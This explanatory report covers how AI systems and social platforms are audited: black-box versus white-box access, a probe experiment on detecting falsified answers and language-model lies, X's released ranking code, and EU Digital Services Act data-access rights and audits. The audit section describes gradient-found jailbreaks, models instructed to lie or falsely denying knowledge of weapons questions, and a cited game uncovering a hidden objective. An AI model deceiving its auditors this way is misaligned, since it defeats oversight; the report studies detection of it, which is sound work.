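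Anthropic had calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, based on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with and without AI. Its January edition lowered this estimate of the total gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks on which Claude fails. The size of the correction is a good reason to treat the total cautiously, particularly as Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. Even an accurate total would not show how much of the gain goes to workers, employers, customers or Anthropic.

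Finding that out takes data on pay, prices and profits, including for people who don't use the product, and a comparison with people whose work AI has affected less. A translator whose agency now uses ChatGPT instead has lost income but isn't in OpenAI's sample. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) came closer by combining Anthropic's index with records from ADP, a large American payroll company, which include people who have never used the product. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, and the falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks. These falls could also have other causes.

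## Reading the code and looking inside the model

Test accounts, drivers' records and company accounts show what a system produces. Auditors can occasionally also read the source code or look inside the model, but experts disagree about how much this adds.

### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access will miss too much. Nobody can try every input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safety training) may look like gibberish that trial and error would almost never find. An auditor with white-box access can work towards a jailbreak step by step using the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which sometimes brings back dangerous abilities that safety training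 had only suppressed.

Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that it doesn't do something. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. A thousand tests could find no problem and still miss an exception. But if a classifier trained on the model's activations can't predict whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not tailoring its answers this way. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier's quality, since a weak one might miss information that is there.

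Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, replied on her blog in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She thinks an audit should decide whether a system treats people badly, and that engineers should find out why. An auditor paid to do both would have a reason to look for problems they could fix. Her example is Optum, an American health company whose software underestimated how ill Black patients were. An outcome test can detect that without anyone looking inside the model. The software made this error because it treated past health spending as a measure of illness, but O'Neil would leave engineers to discover that. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind how it reaches its results.

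O'Neil also says she doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. But that data comes from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists, and ordinary users can't get it. Her access is therefore closer to outside-the-box than to black-box, and part of the disagreement is about what to call her method.

How useful historical records are depends on the kind of harm. They work well for a hiring or lending tool that has made thousands of similar decisions, but they can't help with a model that nobody has used yet, or with a rare disaster that hasn't happened, such as a chatbot helping someone build a weapon. Both sides have a professional interest in the answer. O'Neil sells black-box audits, and three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

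Cen and Alur take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets the auditor see how the system behaves and try inputs that no user has sent yet. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

Companies resist giving auditors more access, mainly because they fear leaks. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run white-box tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality rules, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

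### Measuring what access is worth

Sarah Cen later helped to test when deeper access pays off. In the experiment that she ran with Goyal and Ho, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer one audit question. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources:

- Access: what the probe sees of the model. At the lowest level it sees only the final answer. It then gets numerical scores or probabilities, and after that the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.
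- Data: how many queries the auditor can make.
- Compute: how large the probe is.

They trained probes at every combination of the three, 64 times each, on three audit tasks.

| Task | Question for the auditor | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
| Falsified answers | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
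| Lies | Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness gap, where extra queries helped much more than deeper access, a larger probe was also useful, cutting the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0]|

where *f*(*x*) is the model's yes-or-no prediction, coded as 1 or 0. With 50 queries per group and about half the predictions positive, subtracting one observed average from the other gives a standard error of 0.10. More queries reduce that error directly. This is the kind of audit O'Neil describes, and here the evidence favours her.

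The other two tasks use a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every reply a suspicion score *s*, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*s*(lie) > *s*(honest)) + ½ P(*s*(lie) = *s*(honest))

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75.

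### Catching falsified answers

To falsify an answer, the researchers found a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported that answer instead. A probe given only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare yes or no is plausible for either input.

Seeing the confidence score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. These gains brought the average with full access to only about 0.69, although that includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. When the researchers made the cheating cruder by not matching the confidence of the two inputs, the confidence score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

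The probe performed at chance level when judging answers one at a time, but an auditor who sent one model many related queries could also look for contradictions. Examining the hidden layers would not reveal that a company had answered the real query with a different, better-behaved model, because the query and the layers would still match. Detecting that substitution requires proof of which version is running.

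### Catching lies

The language models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. One of them, Llama, replied that Bishkek "is actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Giving the probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that first layer, 100 labelled replies gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. Using both the layer and 3,000 replies gave 0.98. An auditor negotiating with a company might therefore do better to ask for one layer than for thirty times as much data. But the benefit varied between models, with full access adding 0.21 for Mistral and only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

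These figures probably exaggerate the value of inside access. The probe received the text only as compressed word counts and had no facts about the world to check it against. In this data set, wrong answers were lies and right answers were honest, so an auditor could have caught the lie about Bishkek by checking an encyclopedia. Inside access matters more when the auditor can't look up the truth, for instance when a model's answer denies having information that the model does contain.

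Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on lies of that kind without retraining them. In one set, users stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a question about weapons or hacking, and the model falsely said it did not. In others, models chose an answer they would not normally give, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on the new ones. For denials of knowledge, full access raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87 on Qwen, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 on Llama. Probes that used hidden layers did slightly worse on the new lies when trained on more data, perhaps because they had learned to detect the instruction to deceive.

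The difference between an AUROC of 0.99 and one of 0.67 is larger than it may sound. If the suspicion scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor is willing to flag 5% of honest replies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 95% of lies, while one with 0.67 catches about 15%. If lies are rare, false alarms would far outnumber the lies caught even with the better detector, and the same problem affects counts of rare harmful posts.

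The experiment left out some kinds of access that can matter a great deal, including training data and the ability to retrain the model. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### Reading X's code backwards

According to Bekavac and Mayer, a 2025 review of 176 audit studies found only one that inspected source code, and that study looked at news apps. Their own audit examines the code X released in September 2025. It also tests Elon Musk's 2023 promise that the published code would let anyone "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

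They read the code backwards, in five steps:

1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed.
2. Start from the code that assembles the user's timeline, and follow its connections to those components.
3. Set aside any code that the current product never reaches.
4. Trace each signal back until its source appears in the code or the trail leaves the release.
5. Classify each component by how much of it is visible, and record every missing source as a dead end.

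Anthropic's Claude models helped them to find definitions and trace references through the code, and the two researchers checked every claim against the code themselves. Their four classes are:

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales X's reputation score to between 0 and 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the live values | How far X marks down posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
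| III: interface only | A request to a hidden service, and the signals that come back | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into feeds |

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer follow one post through the system. The post is a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark, and the viewer doesn't follow that user.

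One of about 35 sources finds the reply. Live settings determine which sources run (Class II), and several sources depend on hidden services (Class III). Fixed rules drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it (Class I). Other services then add information, such as the author's checkmark and how well the reply matches the viewer's interests (Class III).

Next, an unreleased model called Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, *p*₁ to *p*₁₅ (Class III). The visible code combines them using weights *w* and two discounts (Class II):

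score = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅) × 0.75 × 0.75

One discount applies because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and the other because the post is a reply. Together they reduce the score to about 56% of its original value, unless X has changed the default values. Grok's filters may then remove the post if X has switched them on. Finally, the code mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other items at fixed positions (Class I). One of those items is a video carousel that draws on a product missing from the release (Class IV).

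### Why the missing weights matter

The public code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero. With those weights, the formula would give every post a score of zero, so the live system must get its weights from somewhere else.

Different weights can reverse the order of two posts. An earlier analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite reported that in 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose the model predicts the following:

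| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply equals one like | Score if a reply equals 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| Post B | 4% | 1% | 0.050 | 0.310 |

Post A ranks higher under equal weights, but post B ranks higher under the 2023 ratio. An outsider who knew the whole formula but not the weights couldn't tell whether X favours posts that people like or posts that start arguments. Published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already updated the published ones once since the release.

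### Real and apparent dead ends

The missing weights are one of 13 dead ends:

| What is missing | Dead ends | Question this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models and the scores that feed them | 4 | How much do the checkmark, an author's reputation and a viewer's interests affect ranking? |
| Grok's instructions, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality"? |
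| Internal lists and the video product | 4 | How does X choose "evergreen" posts, assign its other verification badges and pick videos? |
| Live settings | 2 | Which kinds of engagement does X reward, and which components are on? |

Ten of the 13 are in Classes III and IV, where outsiders can't see any of the logic. The risk from spammers may justify some of the gaps, but outsiders can't judge from the release which ones it justifies.

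A label's name is poor evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Someone posted files from a Muse system online, including a "safety blocklist" of websites that contained the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Grok's "spam" label could be just as misleading.

Old code can mislead auditors too. The 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed but left three older pipelines in the release, with 36 references to settings that the current code doesn't define. These references look like dead ends in the current system, but the 2025 feed never reaches them, and all 36 settings appear in the July 2023 version. Some of the settings belong to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. A journalist who searched the code for "competitor" could easily report that X hides its rivals' posts, even though the 2025 feed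 doesn't use those filters. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have made mistakes of this kind without the third step of their method.

### From the published code to the live feed

Code is good evidence that a mechanism exists, and successive versions can show how it changed. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a New York University analysis of the 2023 release, found that paying for Twitter Blue could double a post's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. The 2025 code no longer applies this boost. Instead, the ranking model receives the author's checkmark status as an input. The code doesn't show whether this raises or lowers a post's score, because that depends on the model, which X has not released. Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing the effect by scoring matching posts with the checkmark switched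 on and off, which X could easily do but outsiders can't.

Reading code can also reveal things that auditors would never detect with a test account. When the Grok layer is on, one of its labels records whether a post leans left, leans right or is neutral. If a logging switch is also on, X counts how many posts of each kind it serves to a viewer and stores the counts with the viewer's user ID. According to comments in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. Unreleased services could still use the records for advertising or other purposes. Both the Grok layer and the logging switch are off by default in the public code.

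The 2023 release also contained code that counted how often posts from particular groups of users appeared. CSMaP noted that Twitter removed this code from the public repository within days, but the removal doesn't prove that the company stopped counting.

Measuring a feed's effect on people takes experiments, because the effect can't be read from the code. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. Turning on the For You feed appeared to move users' opinions in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. An experiment like this can't identify which part of the system is responsible, but the code provides a list of candidates, including the sources of posts, the ranking weights and the checkmark.

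Musk promised in 2023 that outsiders would be able to work out what users will probably see. They can't do this with the September 2025 release, because it doesn't include the ranking model or its weights. The public code was also a poor record of how the system changed. Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository received only two substantive updates in the two and a half years after the first release.

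PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released a separate repository in January 2026, after Musk promised to publish all the recommendation code and to do so again every four weeks. The new version ranks posts using Phoenix, a model based on Grok that predicts each user's reactions from their past behaviour, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The 2025 code included a model of the same name as an alternative to Navi, but it was off by default.

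An update in May 2026 addressed a major gap in the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited. xAI's *X algorithm* (2026), the project's own description, lists a pre-trained model and a program that runs the process from finding posts to ranking them. With a working model, outsiders can now change one input at a time and compare the rankings. xAI also claims that the program combines the two stages as X does in production, but outsiders can't confirm this from the download because they can't see which model and settings X uses for real users.

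## Data access as a legal right

For years, researchers needed a platform's permission to use its logs and other internal records. EU law now gives some researchers a right to such data, but as of mid-September 2026 nobody had won approval to see non-public data under that law.

### Access by permission

In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook data without letting the company veto their findings. Its main data set, released in 2020, covered about 38 million links shared on Facebook, with estimates of how many users had seen, clicked and shared each one.

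In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found that the totals in data Facebook had shared with researchers didn't match the company's own report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the American figures covered only about half of its American users, the ones whose political leanings it could estimate. It blamed a technical error. Doubling the counts would not have corrected the data, because the missing users were not a random sample. Facebook couldn't estimate their leanings, probably because they engaged with little political material, so a study using the data would have overestimated how often Americans saw political misinformation.

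The 2020 election studies gave academics an experiment on real users, which Social Science One could not. Meta worked with outside researchers and changed the feeds of consenting users for three months around the American presidential election. One of the resulting papers, published in *Science* in 2023, compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no clear effect on users' political attitudes.

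While the experiment was running, Facebook also changed the ranked feed to limit false claims about election fraud. In a letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued that these temporary measures had reduced misinformation for the study's control group, the users who kept the ranked feed. Suppose that 5% of posts in the ordinary ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4% in a chronological feed. If the temporary measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%, the experiment will correctly show that ranking lowers exposure from 4% to 3%, but it would be wrong to apply that result to the ordinary feed, where ranking raises exposure from 4% to 5%.

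The researchers replied that their paper had cautioned that a different algorithm might have given different results, and Meta pointed out that it had announced the measures at the time. Both replies are fair, and random assignment made the comparison valid for the feed Facebook was running in those weeks. But few readers of the paper would have known that those weeks were unusual.

Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, writing that the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. One of them, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, also signed the letter to *Science*. They add that the project's official independent observer concluded that such research needs laws like the DSA. Some platforms have told Pierri and colleagues that they still prefer "independence by permission",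 in which academics propose hypotheses and the company tests them.

Companies can also withdraw permission. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that in 2023 Twitter ended free academic use of its API, which lets programs request data in bulk. A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts.

### Two rights in Article 40

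Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two separate rights, one to public data and one to non-public data.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and their view counts | Posts that users have reported, internal moderation guidelines |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Only researchers at a research organisation |
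| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's home country |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both rights apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Both also require the research to concern "systemic risks". The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these as illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, minors and well-being.

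Under paragraph 4, researchers can also study whether a platform's measures against these risks work. In principle, this includes whether a safety measure reduced harm, the question that outsiders have found hardest to answer. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said that researchers had asked for data from platforms' own A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a feature. If a platform had tested a safety measure this way, its records would contain the missing control group. But a platform can object that the requested data don't exist, so the right doesn't help if the company never ran such a test.

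### From application to access

An application for non-public data goes through six stages:

1. The researcher works out what to ask for. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the existing ones as underdeveloped and superficial. Applicants may ask for data that a catalogue doesn't list, if they can guess that it exists.
2. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the platform's country. The home regulator gives only a preliminary opinion. The other one decides, and for most platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated.
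3. Within 80 working days, or about four months, the regulator either refuses or sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. It can give itself more time if it explains why.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that handing them over would endanger its security or its trade secrets. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can lead the regulator to set stricter conditions.
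5. If they still disagree, the platform can propose mediation. The regulator doesn't have to take part and keeps the final decision. A platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing at all may have to go to court, as the Irish law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* advises its clients, and the time limits for doing so are tight.
6. The researcher receives the data or analyses them in a secure environment, on the terms that the regulator has set. The regulator can end the access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

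A researcher who passes this process is called a "vetted researcher". The DSA sets the criteria, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises in seven points. One of the first teams to apply has published a frank account of trying to meet them.

### The first applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted to know how money had driven political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, for instance through hidden influencer marketing. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API didn't reliably supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi report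 in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed five of the seven criteria.

| Applicants must show that they | Result |
|---|---|
| Belong to a research organisation | Failed |
| Are independent of commercial interests | Failed |
| Have disclosed their funding | No objection reported |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed |
| Need the data and time frames they ask for | Failed |
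| Are studying systemic risks or measures against them | No objection reported |
| Will publish their results free of charge | Failed |

Some of these failures had little to do with the research. The team members worked full time at universities, but they had sent proof of this in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't accept. The regulator also wanted a better explanation of what the team would publish and how that fitted with data protection. Other objections were more substantive, because the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it requested.

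Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. But the regulator published its guidance for applicants only in February 2026, the same month as the refusal, so careful preparation would have been difficult in October.

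Others fared no better in the months that followed. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for social media data. A Commission official confirmed at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 16 September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, Weller told her audience that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. They were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. The first approval should be easy to notice, because regulators have to publish an overview of every reasoned request on the portal.

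Up to that point, the right to non-public data had not helped anyone check a platform claim. Regulators have reason to be careful, since the data can be very sensitive and a badly drafted request could fail in court. But the process also favours researchers who already have money. Pierri and colleagues describe a circle in which academics need data to win a grant, and need a grant to pay for the months of work it takes to apply for the data.

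### X and public data

The right to public data has been in force for longer. The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for breaching this right. The rest was for its blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

The details became public when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, who regard the DSA as censorship, posted a partly redacted copy of the decision. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how X handled applications, based on that copy. For the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It told the Commission about only three employees who handled them, all part-time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another.

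X also read the law narrowly. It turned down researchers based outside the EU and required projects to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the Union. A study of foreign interference in elections around the world would not have qualified, even if some of the elections were European. The Commission rejected this reading and held that platforms must provide public data free of charge, that applicants can live anywhere and need no institutional affiliation, and that research on how people use a platform qualifies as well as research on its design. X's concerns about confidentiality were also hard to believe, since it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

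X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) presents this as X's general acceptance rate, although it describes one month. Researchers also report their own applications to a tracker at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. In those reports, X rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026). Self-reports can be skewed in the same way as volunteered pay records, but that wouldn't easily explain why TikTok's approval rate was so much higher.

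In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will speed up its screening, stop charging eligible researchers and change its terms so that they no longer forbid those researchers to scrape public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to do this and must then have an outside auditor assess the changes. The board of national regulators considered the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points.

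Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, see a weakness in X's promise about scraping. X would no longer forbid scraping by contract, but it doesn't promise to allow it, so it could still block the programs that researchers use.

X's owners are trying to overturn the fine and filed three cases at the EU's General Court in February 2026, one of them in Elon Musk's own name, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises one case and lists eight arguments. Most concern who is liable, the procedure or the other infringements, but the seventh is that the Commission read the researchers' right too broadly. If the court agreed, every large platform could give researchers less access. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M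 EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will support the challenge.

Researchers may be able to go to court instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based group that studies elections, wanted X's public data to look for manipulation before the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026. X refused, calling DRI an activist organisation. On 17 February, less than eight weeks before the vote, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide the data, including the reach and engagement of posts (Reuters, *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026).

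The court held that researchers themselves have a right to the data and can sue where they are based, so they don't have to go to Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who work for DRI and the legal charity that helped it to sue, regard this as a breakthrough. They also acknowledge that DRI had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to go to court, and that other German courts are free to decide differently. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, points out that the EU's courts have not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

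In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok, the two companies with the most developed research tools, were not giving researchers adequate access to public data. It said their procedures were burdensome and the data often incomplete or unreliable. Preliminary findings carry no penalty, and companies can contest them or offer commitments, as the shopping site AliExpress did in its own case.

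### Whether the data are complete

A platform can approve every application for data access and still supply poor data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested for this by comparing what users see with what researchers can retrieve. They ran one test account on Instagram's Explore feed for nearly four months before the 2024 American election, and one on TikTok's For You feed for seven weeks before the 2025 German election. Both accounts engaged mainly with political posts. A program saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, more than 4,000 posts in all. Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer searched for the same posts through each company's research tool.

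Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because they came from accounts with too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high. Some of the missing videos had already reached millions of views. Both companies' tools can take four days to add new content, so they never include Stories and live streams that vanish after a day.

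Losses like these would bias an estimate of harm. The better a platform is at removing harmful posts after people have seen them, the safer it will look in the research data. In a hypothetical feed of 10,000 posts, 100 break the rules. By the time researchers query the tool, the platform has removed 60 of those 100, and 500 harmless posts have also disappeared. The researchers find 40 violations among the remaining 9,440 posts, or 0.4%, although 1% of the posts in the original feed broke the rules.

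The tools also leave out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sends a browser 186 fields for a video but gives researchers only 32 of them, a loss of 83%. That percentage can exaggerate how much is lost, because it counts an internal identification number the same as a label marking AI-generated content. But according to Bekavac and Palmieri, the missing fields are largely those that record the platform's own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that it has pushed a post down the ranking. Without them, researchers can study what users post but learn little about how the platform treats it.

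Two accounts with a strong interest in politics can't show what share of all Instagram or TikTok content is missing. Meta's tool also uses its own identification numbers, so the researchers had to match Instagram posts partly by hand and may have made some errors. Both companies have since changed their rules on what counts as public. The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible", so companies can decide what it covers, and Meta has changed its definition three times.

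Some gaps matter particularly for claims about teenagers. *TikTok's Research API* (2025), a separate test of the tool, notes that the version for academics leaves out posts by minors, while the restricted environment TikTok offers other researchers allows only aggregated analysis of those posts. View counts also don't show who the viewers were, so even perfect public data could not show what share of teenagers had seen violent posts. This is one reason researchers want the non-public data.

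Researchers who get a platform's internal data will have more trouble checking whether it is complete than they do with public data. Bekavac and Mayer could compare Meta's tool with a real feed because test accounts receive public posts, but nobody outside the company has a second copy of its internal logs. Giglietto caught the error in the Social Science One data only because Facebook happened to publish other figures that contradicted it. Researchers could compare a platform's files with records that volunteers donate, though only for those volunteers. They can also ask for documentation, including the changelogs that platforms are supposed to supply with the data. A good changelog would have warned readers of the 2020 election study about the emergency measures, if the company had recorded them.

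Goanta and Iamnitchi expect the contracts to forbid sharing the data with anyone outside the research team, including journal reviewers, so other researchers may struggle to check the analysis.

### Questions and companies the law doesn't reach

*Data Access for Researchers*, an analysis by CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, calls the requirement to study systemic risks the greatest limitation of the system. This requirement excludes most questions about money. Goanta and Iamnitchi seem to have met it with a project about payments, but their project concerned the effect of payments on an election. A study of whether TikTok gives creators a fair share of its revenue would be much harder to present as research on a systemic risk. A study of whether an algorithm pays women less than men might qualify more easily, because non-discrimination is one of the fundamental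 rights on the list.

Drivers and musicians face a more basic obstacle, since neither Uber nor Spotify is a designated platform. Size may not be the only reason Uber isn't designated. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that its service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service, whereas the DSA regulates online intermediaries. Subject access requests therefore remain the main legal route to evidence about drivers' pay.

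In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, the gaming platform Roblox and ChatGPT to its list, according to Peers. The DSA has no category for AI chatbots, so the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine. In principle, researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for data about risks to ChatGPT's users in the EU instead of relying on the company's own studies of how people use it. They would still have to show that their question concerns a systemic risk, which rules out most research on who profits from AI.

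Services can also leave the list. When the Commission dropped Stripchat, a pornographic video site, researchers lost their right to its data. The threshold counts users of all ages, so it can miss a platform that is very important to one group. The EU has roughly 23 million people aged 13 to 17. If all of them used an app each month and nobody else did, it would have about half the users it needs to qualify, and researchers would have no right under Article 40 to check its claims about teenagers' safety.

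## Audits that the law requires and the company pays for

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to hire auditors each year. These auditors have a right of access to premises, staff and data, including the internal records that researchers have struggled to get under Article 40. New York City's law on automated hiring tools and Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads also rely on auditors that companies pay.

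### How a DSA audit runs

The platform chooses the auditor, signs the contract and pays the bill. Article 37 puts some limits on the relationship. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the past year, and its fee can't depend on the result. After ten years in a row, the platform has to find another firm. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

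In the first round, these firms used their usual methods and worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. Under it, an auditor can inspect documents, settings or samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure independently. This takes a lot of the platform's time. Meta (2024) said that a team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours supporting its first audit, about a year's work for 11 full-time employees.

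The European Commission's rules require audit evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable. They don't define how much is sufficient, as Solarova and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Checkbox*, so the auditor decides. Where the law is vague, some audits used benchmarks that the platform had defined, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. It can also decline to give a conclusion, which auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. Unless the conclusion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable. The platform must then make the changes or explain publicly why it won't. It also removes confidential material from the audit report and publishes the rest, including the auditor's tests and conclusions for each obligation.

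### What the audits concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG also audits platforms, so it is partly reviewing its own work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
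| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions behind them. A platform with 60 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each would have about a 98% chance of receiving a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms.

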